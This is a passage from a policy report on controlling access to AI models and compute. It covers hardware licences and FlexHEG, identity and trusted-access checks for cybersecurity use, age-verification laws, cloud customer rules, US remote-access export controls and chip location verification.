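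Parts of this idea resemble the key release described earlier. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, and the security company Mithril have demonstrated hardware control over a model's weights. OpenAI proposed in 2024 that weights should stay encrypted until they reach accelerators belonging to authorised parties. FlexHEG would add the physical enclosure and rules that the device's owner could not change.

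Binding weights to devices leaves less room for error than limiting training. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker would have to compromise many chips to get round rules on developing models, but perhaps only one to extract a powerful model. Copies of that model would then run on any suitable hardware.

### When the hardware could be ready

| Version | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Licence added by firmware update | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a sturdier version, 12 to deploy at best | Petrie, 2024 |
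| Licence built into new chips | 2–4 years | Petrie, 2024 |
| One FlexHEG version, fitted to existing chips | Under 2 years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 |
| FlexHEG, if it proves easy to integrate | 2–4 years | Petrie and Aarne, 2025 |
| FlexHEG built into chips, with older chips displaced from leading AI development | 3.7–7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne, 2025 |

These figures are estimates of how long the work would take once it started. The last one combines 1 to 4 years to change all the leading chip designs with 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the process would end between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for a wave of data centre construction. They estimated that a major outside development effort would cost $10 million to $100 million.

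The 2024 memo forecast convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Yet in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed hardware-enforced licences, remote disablement and FlexHEG's verifiable claims as needing research and development. In May 2026 *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* stated that offline licensing did not exist on current hardware. The short time estimated for a firmware licence also depended on the manufacturer's help, because AI chips with secure boot accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

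### Chips already in use

Until new chips are built with a licensing mechanism, the number of chips without one will grow every month. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that this gap will last as long as the chips already installed remain useful, since many of them lack the firmware needed for an upgrade.

Petrie (2024) is more hopeful about the H100. Nvidia's public documents indicate that the chip rejects unsigned firmware and can block a return to older versions, which are two of the main requirements. Governments could order owners to update the firmware, or make the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in future purchases. But the chip also has to record which licences it has used, and Petrie did not know how much secure memory was free, guessing tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence uses one bit, 100 bits would last less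 than two years with weekly licences. Longer licences would use fewer bits but let a stolen chip run for longer.

Aarne and Petrie propose taking a census of existing chips, then recalling some to fit them with FlexHEG hardware. Baker and colleagues think external monitoring devices may be the best way to adapt old hardware, and warn that insecure chips may otherwise need replacing. MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to switch off any chip whose activity inspectors cannot verify.

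These replies are more convincing for training models than for running them. Petrie and Aarne's 2.7 to 3.9 years is how long old chips matter to leading AI development, but a chip too slow to help train a leading model can still run one. If a census missed 1% of chips and those chips were scattered among many owners, a secret 39,000-chip training run would be unlikely, but any one of those owners could still generate billions of tokens a month.

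### Home graphics cards

Aarne and Petrie would exempt gaming cards, although they say the best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data centre chips. They doubt that anyone could train a very powerful model across large numbers of home computers, and they expect intelligence agencies to notice anyone stockpiling cards. Recalling the cards already in people's homes would be impractical, so restrictions on new ones would achieve little. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, does not cover consumer cards and leaves the question of whether they could be used for violations to further research.

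Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious users could run and adjust models on home graphics cards, but argue that these users would be unlikely to obtain the weights of powerful models, because FlexHEG devices would protect the weights. That depends on developers keeping their best models closed, and open-weight models are not far behind. Exempting home cards fits a treaty on training well enough, but if the aim is to require permission to run models, the exemption leaves out any model that is already public and small enough for a gaming card.

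### Whether hardware can replace inspectors

According to the 2024 memo, FlexHEG would remove the need for central chip registries, location checks and human inspections. By April 2025 its developers had largely given this up. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that nobody could justify complete trust in the enclosure until it had been widely used, so early versions would probably need occasional inspections. Those inspections would require a registry, because inspectors need to know where the chips are.

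The devices could still protect the contents of the work, since an inspector can check a case for tampering without seeing the model inside. But the strongest privacy claim for the hardware no longer holds for the versions that might be built first. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, which makes chip controls less essential to an agreement between governments.

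### Who holds the signing key

Anyone who stole the licensing authority's private key could issue unlimited licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who present the licence as a "pause button" for AI, list forged licences among its main risks. Destroying every copy of the key would be as serious, because no chip could ever renew its licence. Petrie recommends backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and licences that last for days so that a network failure doesn't stop work at once.

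A legitimate holder of the key may also abuse it, for example by refusing licences to a rival country or a political opponent. The usual reply is to divide the power among several parties, say five states with a key each, but the number of signatures required involves a trade-off.

| Signatures a licence needs | Keys a thief must steal | States that must refuse to disable a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
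| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

In a 2024 paper, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from perhaps two thirds of the approved regulators, mainly as a defence against theft. Aarne and Petrie, who are worried about abuse, suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. That would stop a single government from shutting down its rivals' chips, but it would also let one careless or friendly government license anybody.

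The FlexHEG proposal includes further protections. It would keep enforcement off personal devices and give every chip a baseline of permitted work that no authority could take away, such as any computation on a small enough cluster. The baseline is difficult to set, because a generous one would greatly weaken the rule and a very low one would protect nobody. Petrie and Aarne add that a security flaw in the baseline would be impossible to fix without users' cooperation.

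Dalrymple's original concept would also have restricted future rules, so that no later government could add surveillance or a requirement to report back. The 2025 paper says it is doubtful that early versions could do this, and that there is little guarantee that those in power would agree to limit themselves. It argues that the best way to preserve the spirit of the original is to use the devices only for verification, with no forced updates. Owners could then refuse to prove anything, and governments would have to respond with sanctions or other pressure. This would take away the key holder's power to shut a chip down, but the chip would then run for anyone who had it, including a thief.

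## The case for checking who the user is

Attestation and chip licences apply to machines, so an attacker with approved hardware passes as easily as a defender. Checks on the user are meant to tell the two apart. OpenAI and Anthropic already run such checks for some kinds of work, mostly in cybersecurity. Some proposals would also have cloud companies check the customers who rent their chips.

### One request, two kinds of user

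The best argument for identity checks is that attackers and defenders often need the same help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The correct answer is the same list of flaws whatever the user intends, so the request alone gives a filter little evidence of that intent.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). In this invented example, 9,900 of them are defenders and 100 are attackers. If the company refuses everyone, the defenders go without help, and if it serves everyone, it equips all 100 attackers. If it serves only people who pass an identity check, and 90% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers pass, it serves 8,910 defenders and 10 attackers. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on the two pass rates and on how much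 damage those 10 attackers can do.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. A company that knows nothing about its users has to apply the same restrictions to everybody, but if it can identify some of them, it can relax the restrictions for those people only. Supporters therefore present identity checks as a way to give people more access than they would otherwise get. OpenAI adds that it would be neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and prefers objective criteria that software can increasingly apply.

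Identity checks also make bans harder to evade. Someone who loses an account tied to an email address can open another in minutes, but if each passport can verify only one account, they need a second passport or a helper. The same limit also hinders anyone who wants hundreds of accounts, for example to copy a model by distillation. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) describes OpenAI's one-organisation limit for developers as a barrier to people who register accounts in bulk and resell them.

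Identity checks also help hold users accountable. If someone uses a model in an attack, investigators can trace the requests to a named person if the company kept a record of them. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* adds that AI agents now book flights and edit files for people, which raises the legal question of who gave the instruction.

A verified security professional with a clean record may still turn to crime, and a criminal may pay someone else to complete the on-camera identity check. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for its cybersecurity programme, says the company does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse and combines them with other safeguards.

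The benefit may also be temporary. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as its restricted Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that view, restricting access gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers get similar tools.

### What happens during a check

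Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a typical procedure. Anthropic pays an outside company, Persona, to run it. The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Persona rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. The user may then have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says the process usually takes less than five minutes.

The selfie has to be live because otherwise anyone with a stolen passport could submit a picture of its owner. In June 2026, some ChatGPT users had to turn their heads and blink, according to Wallstreetcn. Software measures the geometry of the face and compares these measurements, called a template, with the photograph on the document.

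Persona collects and stores the images, and Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems. But Anthropic's staff can view the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, and Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them. Persona may also use the data to improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing, but it will comply with valid legal demands.

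The privacy policy, quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, gives a fuller list of what a check can collect: an image of the document, the details printed on it, a photo or video of the user, face templates and the result.

A check can be designed to limit what the AI company learns about the user. Huxiu reports that when an adult proves their age to ChatGPT, OpenAI learns only that the person is an adult. The verifier still sees the person's identity document, and a leak at the verifier would expose it.

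### Who has to show a document

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic demands an identity document from everyone, though news reports have often made these checks sound universal. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company "occasionally" needs more information from users, and Anthropic describes its checks as covering "a few use cases". TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'* opened by saying that Claude users would soon need government ID "in order to use the service", although its headline was narrower. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* described OpenAI's 2025 rule as a requirement for "its users".

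The OpenAI rule Forrester had in mind applies to organisations that build software on OpenAI's models. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), the company introduced the check in April 2025 as a condition for using its advanced models through the API. Someone in the organisation has to show government ID from a supported country, and at launch each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. Under the current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and further attempts may lead to blocked access. Some products also require a business check, in which OpenAI may compare the applicant's details with official registration or tax records. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had.

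Anthropic began limited checks in April 2026 and changed its privacy policy on 8 July to cover them. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says that the company "may ask you to confirm your age or identity" and that the change applies only to the Free, Pro and Max plans. Business customers come under separate terms.

Anthropic has given two accounts of who will face a check. A spokesperson said the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. But Anthropic's help page says users may also see the prompt when they try to use certain capabilities, or during "routine platform integrity checks". The Miami Herald noted that this wording is broader. Both accounts may be accurate if the spokesperson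 was describing current practice and the written terms allow more checks than Anthropic now makes. If so, Anthropic could check many more people without changing its policy again.

A check can also end in a ban. Anthropic's help page lists possible reasons, including being under 18 and having opened the account from an unsupported location. In October, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, that Anthropic had suspended them after a check. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

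### Trusted access for security work

The companies ask for much more from people who want help with hacking techniques. Trusted access programmes give vetted users capabilities that the companies withhold from the public. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. In April it announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the most trusted of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work. The programme is now part of a product range called Daybreak. Anthropic's equivalent had one level of access until October 2026, when the company split it into three, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

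| Programme and tier | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with a paid plan | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Writing exploits and staging authorised attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
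| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models too, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

To get Defense Access, an individual shows ID, describes their security work and accepts the terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access depends on a professional record. A security firm can qualify with a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, or with a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. It reviews applications for Specialized Access together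 with the US government and sets no target time for a decision.

These criteria are specific enough that an applicant can see in advance roughly what counts. They also favour people who already have a career in the field. A talented student with no employer can get Defense Access but can't apply for the higher tiers. At OpenAI, individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI says leaves the ordinary safeguards in place on GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest model. Even organisations in the Red tier need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialised model.

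Approval never removes every restriction. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference in all three tiers. Membership affects only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified security researcher gets no extra help with biology. OpenAI keeps the relaxed setting off until the user switches it on.

Both companies also try to stop members from passing on their access, because one verified firm could otherwise forward requests from thousands of strangers. OpenAI forbids members to resell access or build it into products for customers. Anthropic requires separate approval before a security firm can use Claude on a client's behalf. If the firm's staff do the work, the client may receive only finished results that the staff have reviewed. If an organisation exceeds its permitted number of users in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces lose access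 until it is back within the limit.

Members usually also have to give up some privacy. Anthropic requires everyone in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, unless their organisation has an exemption. OpenAI decides separately whether to approve access to Daybreak and whether to allow zero data retention.

### Why OpenAI requires a physical key

An identity check shows who opened an account, but a thief with the password can use it afterwards. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to have a hardware security key, a small device that holds a secret for signing in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported a starting date of 1 September 2026, but OpenAI later gave existing members until 1 October, according to its help pages.

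The physical key works much like the attested chips described earlier. It stores a private key that nobody can copy. When a member registers it, the hardware sends signed information about which model of key it is, and OpenAI checks that information. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. A member can still lend someone the physical key but can't sell copies of it.

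This makes access easier to lose. A member who no longer has a qualifying key registered, or who switches off the required security settings, can lose approval and may have to repeat the identity check. Someone who loses every sign-in method can use a recovery code and wait 48 hours, but without one they may lose the account for good.

Forrester found a weakness in how the rule might apply to automated programs. If a person has to use the key by hand before each call to the model, the program may stop when nobody is available. If some calls don't require the key, a thief could take over an open session. Forrester also noted that people in some countries may be unable to buy the keys, and suggested a passkey held in software on one device as a more convenient alternative.

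### Project Glasswing

Anthropic was more selective in its first release of Mythos Preview and chose the organisations itself. It feared that the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely, so in April 2026 it released the model through Project Glasswing to organisations that would use it for defence. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026).

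By June there were about 50 partners, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Many of these organisations worked in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations mainly by how much harm a successful attack on their code could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements before they got access.

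By then the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This shows how useful early access can be, but not that restricting the model prevented any attacks. It also shows how much those without access can lose. Only two hundred organisations had access, while Anthropic itself estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

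Within six months, Anthropic moved from choosing partners by their importance to letting people apply with proof of who they are and what they do. From October 2026, all three tiers of its verification programme include Mythos models, so an independent researcher can apply for a version with some safeguards relaxed.

### What happens after a refusal

Users whose document fails Anthropic's check get several attempts and can then contact the company. Banned users can send an appeal form to Anthropic's own Safeguards team. Applicants rejected from the security programme keep any lower tier that Anthropic has approved and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

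OpenAI offers users less recourse. Its staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, and users can retry or appeal only if the process allows it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported that OpenAI's programme had refused them even though Persona had confirmed their identity, and that support staff said they could not escalate the case. The researcher said Anthropic's programme had accepted them instantly. Although one post cannot show how common such refusals are, it illustrates a drawback of automated criteria, which treat everyone alike but leave nobody with the authority to correct a mistake.

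### Age checks have a different purpose

Many of the document checks people encounter exist to protect children. A company that wants to keep minors away from certain content only needs to know whether a user is old enough. It doesn't need to know the user's name or recognise the same person later.

Since January 2026, OpenAI has used software to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is a minor. According to Wallstreetcn, the estimate is based on how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how they typically use the service and what age they gave. ChatGPT restricts some content for users classified as under 18. Adults have to prove their age only if they are misclassified and want the restrictions removed. They can do so with a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on where they live.

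In October 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would require more than a guess at a user's age. As introduced, the bill would make chatbot companies verify every user's age, with a government document or another reasonable method, and ban AI companions for minors. A self-declared date of birth would not be enough. Of the measures described here, the bill comes closest to the universal check that some news reports wrongly attributed to the companies.

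Congress has been considering several child-safety bills. The House passed a package by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that it left out a duty of care that senators consider essential. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) described a competing Senate measure as an obstacle. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some about chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Bills that have not passed both chambers when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

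California's Digital Age Assurance Act, signed in October 2025 and due to apply from 1 January 2027, uses a method that requires no document. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system must ask for the user's age or date of birth, which a parent enters for a child. Apps then receive a signal that places the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. A chatbot app would learn the group but not the user's name or birthday. The method's weakness is that whoever sets up the device can enter a false age.

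The Texas App Store Accountability Act is stricter. It would require app stores to verify each account holder's age, link a minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent for each download or purchase. The store would pass the user's age group to the app's developer. A federal judge blocked the law on free-speech grounds in December 2025, about a week before it was due to take effect, and Texas appealed.

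Both state laws separate the party that knows the user's age from the company that runs the chatbot. A bank, phone company or government office that already knows someone's date of birth could also confirm their age, sending the chatbot company only the words "over 18". OpenAI's and Anthropic's own document checks make this harder because neither company accepts a digital driving licence, which could be designed to reveal only a person's age.

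Proof of age can't replace an identity check because it reveals so little. Millions of people share the same "adult" signal, so a company can't use it to recognise someone it has banned or to trace an attack. The need to protect children also doesn't justify keeping an adult's passport number. Anthropic's privacy policy puts age and identity in a single clause, which makes it harder for users to tell which purpose a request serves.

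### Real-name rules in China

China goes furthest in tying the use of AI services to legal identity. Its Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services, in force since January 2023, cover software that generates text, images, audio or video, including systems that answer questions. Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities using, for example, a mobile phone number, an identity card number or the national online identity service. Providers may not let unverified users publish information through their services.

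A phone number is enough to meet the rule, because Chinese phone companies must already check a customer's identity before they activate a number. The user types in a code from a text message, and the authorities can find the user's name through the phone company, so the AI company may never see an identity document.

The rules written specifically for generative AI are less explicit. An April 2023 draft would have required providers to collect users' real identity information. The final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, dropped that requirement, but the deep synthesis rules still apply.

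Since July 2025, people in China have also been able to apply for a national online identity, a code that confirms who they are without giving a website their name or identity card number. Using the code is voluntary. The state issues it and can still link it to a person.

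## The case for controls on cloud providers and chip locations

The identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on rented cloud chips. Some researchers and legislators want the cloud company to identify that person. Related proposals call for tracking where the chips are.

### Why supporters start with data centres

The case for these controls begins with the size of the models, because anyone who wants to offer a trillion-weight model to thousands of users will almost certainly use a data centre. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take up roughly 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. A single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips can hold the whole model in its 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory. The best gaming cards of 2025 had 32 gigabytes each, so a hobbyist would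 need 32 of them, or 16 after compressing the weights to half a byte each.

A handful of companies run most of the big data centres. A government can write to these companies, inspect them and fine them, and many already employ staff to deal with export rules. Customer checks at these companies do not affect home computers and need no new chips, whereas the chip licences described earlier depend on hardware that nobody has built.

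Renting out a chip also gives its owner more control than selling it does. Egan and Heim made this point in 2023 in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, one of the first detailed proposals of this kind. An exporter who sells chips to the wrong buyer cannot get them back, but a cloud company can limit how many chips a customer uses and can suspend the account at any time. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to make cloud companies identify their largest AI customers, keep records on them and report the high-risk ones. The threshold for these rules would change as the technology did, so that most customers would not notice the scheme. They were mainly concerned with the development of the most advanced models and with gaps in export controls.

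In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues took the idea further by arguing that cloud companies should secure the systems they host, keep records, verify what customers claim about their work, and enforce the rules by cutting off violators. The last two roles could apply to running a model as well as to training one. A regulator that had banned a service could tell the cloud company to close the operator's account, which would stop the service immediately. An operator who had kept a copy of the weights elsewhere would still have to find other chips to run them on.

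### What a cloud company can see

Cloud companies need account, payment and usage records to send bills, so they already hold much of the information these proposals call for. They also see the internet addresses customers log in from.

A cloud company can calculate the maximum computation a customer could have done from the number of chips rented and the length of the rental. For example, 1,000 H100s running for 30 days at 10^15 operations a second each can perform at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations. That is about a fortieth of 10^26, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, since revoked. The company can therefore rule out a training run of that size on those machines without looking at the customer's stored data. But if the customer splits the work evenly between four cloud companies, each sees only a quarter of it, and only a body that receives reports from all four can calculate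 the total.

Network traffic and power use are further clues to whether chips are training a model or running one. During training, large numbers of chips exchange results after every step, so the traffic between them is heavy and regular for weeks, while little data leaves the building. A model in service usually runs on small groups of chips, and its outside traffic rises and falls with its users' working day. Heim and colleagues argue that providers can tell large-scale training from inference using such non-confidential information, most of which they already have.

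These records are useful to a regulator who worries about training, but much less useful for deciding who may run a model, because they don't show which model is running or what anyone asks it. A hospital's chatbot and a program that writes fraudulent emails might each rent eight chips of the same type and generate similar traffic. To tell them apart, the cloud company would have to read the customer's data, which it could do on an ordinary virtual machine but not on a confidential one.

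Many cloud customers also run models for other people. If a start-up rents 100 chips and sells access to an open-weight model, the cloud company may have the start-up's registration papers and a director's passport but know nothing about the start-up's users. A rule meant to identify those users would have to require the start-up to check them.

### The customer-identification rule of 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to collect and verify foreign customers' names, addresses, contact details, sources of payment and IP addresses. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same.

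The proposal would also have required cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their chips to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

The reporting duty would have affected few customers, but the duty to identify foreigners applied to rentals of any size and would have covered a student in Nairobi who rented one chip for an afternoon. It applied to the account regardless of use, so it would have covered inference as fully as training. It would also have affected Americans, since a company cannot tell that a customer is foreign without asking.

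The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without issuing a final version. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duty. The identification duty rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which the revocation did not affect.

### Renting a chip as a form of export

Since then, American policy on cloud customers has developed mostly through export controls, which depend on where a customer comes from. US law requires a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China, but for years companies could rent them to Chinese customers over the internet without one. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its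 export rules, and repeated that view in 2014. A company in Shanghai that could not import a chip could therefore use the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that renting would increase China's supply of advanced computing power by about 60% in 2026, if reports that it could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s are right. That implies that China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from other sources.

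The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over such rentals. The House of Representatives passed its version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version the month before. The Senate version covers customers from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), if a Chinese firm wanted to rent a cluster of controlled chips abroad, Commerce could require a licence after finding a risk to national security, but it would not have to.

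The two versions define "cloud service" differently. The US standards agency NIST sorts these services into three types according to how much of the system the provider runs for the customer.

| Type of service | What the customer gets | Senate bill | IAPS's proposed wording | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Computing power, on which the customer installs everything else | Covered | Covered | Covered |
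| Platform | Ready-made tools for training or running a model | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Software | A finished program, such as a chatbot | Not covered | Not covered | Apparently covered |

IAPS considers the Senate's definition too narrow because a company denied access to bare chips could still train the same model on a managed platform. IAPS proposes wording that would cover any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. Because this wording includes "operate", the licence requirement could apply to someone who only wants to run an existing model.

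The House text goes further. Most people use AI through finished software, so a law that covers software services could let the government decide which foreigners may use an American model at all, a much larger power than control over rented chips. IAPS warns that a broad definition risks giving the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software, but it does not rule out including software. It suggests that Congress could use the bill to settle what BIS may do about access to models.

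### The remote access rule

Without waiting for the Senate, the Commerce Department put into force on 19 November 2026 the rule set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order requires agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

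The rule gets around the old opinions by regulating the chips. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the companies' ultimate parent is based in one of those places. BIS will consider applications case by case.

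The requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand bought its chips for local customers, its owner or operator must get a licence before renting a large number of them to a Chinese company. Owners or operators already serving such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports.

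To comply, data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed places. This is close to a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies, but its purpose is narrower than that of the 2024 proposal. A data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customer but not whether the customer intends to commit fraud, so a criminal gang in Bucharest would pass this check.

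Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which score about 36,000 each. Computing power in linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and work as a unit, counts towards the same threshold.

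BIS says it wants to stop hostile governments and companies from using American chips for "training or running" advanced models. The threshold is better suited to stopping training. At full speed, 760 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. But under the cautious assumptions used earlier, the same chips running a model with 100 billion active weights could produce close to a billion 1,000-token answers every month. A Chinese company could therefore run a large AI service without reaching the threshold.

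The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. To apply this exemption, the data centre's operator has to know what kind of model a customer is running, which it can't learn from billing records alone. The customer might declare that the chips run a recommender, or the operator might ask for proof, which attestation could provide.

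The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as an important step. Morrison Foerster is more critical of the rule's legal reasoning and calls some of BIS's claims about earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". Even with the rule in place, there is still a case for the Remote Access Security Act. Because the rule applies to exports and transfers of chips, and its summary refers to overseas data centres, it does not clearly cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. A future administration could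 also withdraw the rule without a vote in Congress.

BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

### Finding a chip by timing its replies

A government can use a customer check to learn who is renting a chip, but only if the chip is still in the data centre where it should be. Smuggling cases have given legislators reason to doubt that chips stay put, and location verification is meant to check whether they do.

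The method relies on the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a chip a message and gets the reply after t milliseconds, the signal spent at most t/2 milliseconds travelling each way, so

distance ≤ 200 × t/2 = 100 × t kilometres

A reply after 1 millisecond places the chip within 100 kilometres of the server.

The chip itself has to reply, or a smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Beijing. The chip therefore has to sign a nonce, as in attestation. The computer in Singapore would have to forward the nonce to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, and the round trip would take at least 45 milliseconds.

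A chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, unless somebody has extracted its key. A slow reply may mean that the chip has moved, or only that the network is busy. If a chip is 300 kilometres from the server, the cable route is one and a half times as long as the straight line, and the equipment adds 1 millisecond, the reply takes 5.5 milliseconds. That time shows only that the chip is within 550 kilometres of the server. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest result removes much of the delay from congestion, but not the delay from an indirect cable route.

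The verifier also needs a trusted server near each approved site. A server in Tokyo cannot show that a chip is in Singapore rather than Beijing, because Beijing is much closer to Tokyo and any reply time that fits Singapore also fits Beijing. Even with a server in Singapore, a 2-millisecond reply would not show whether the chip was there or in Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait. That seldom matters for export controls on China, but it would matter for any rule that treated Singapore and Malaysia differently.

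### Nvidia's change of position

The industry long maintained that chips could not be tracked after sale, and Nvidia said publicly that it could not track its own products. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who worked as a particle physicist and designed chips before entering Congress, disagreed. In May 2025 he told Reuters that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. He wanted rules that would require location tracking and stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The second measure is an example of the chips that refuse work, described earlier.

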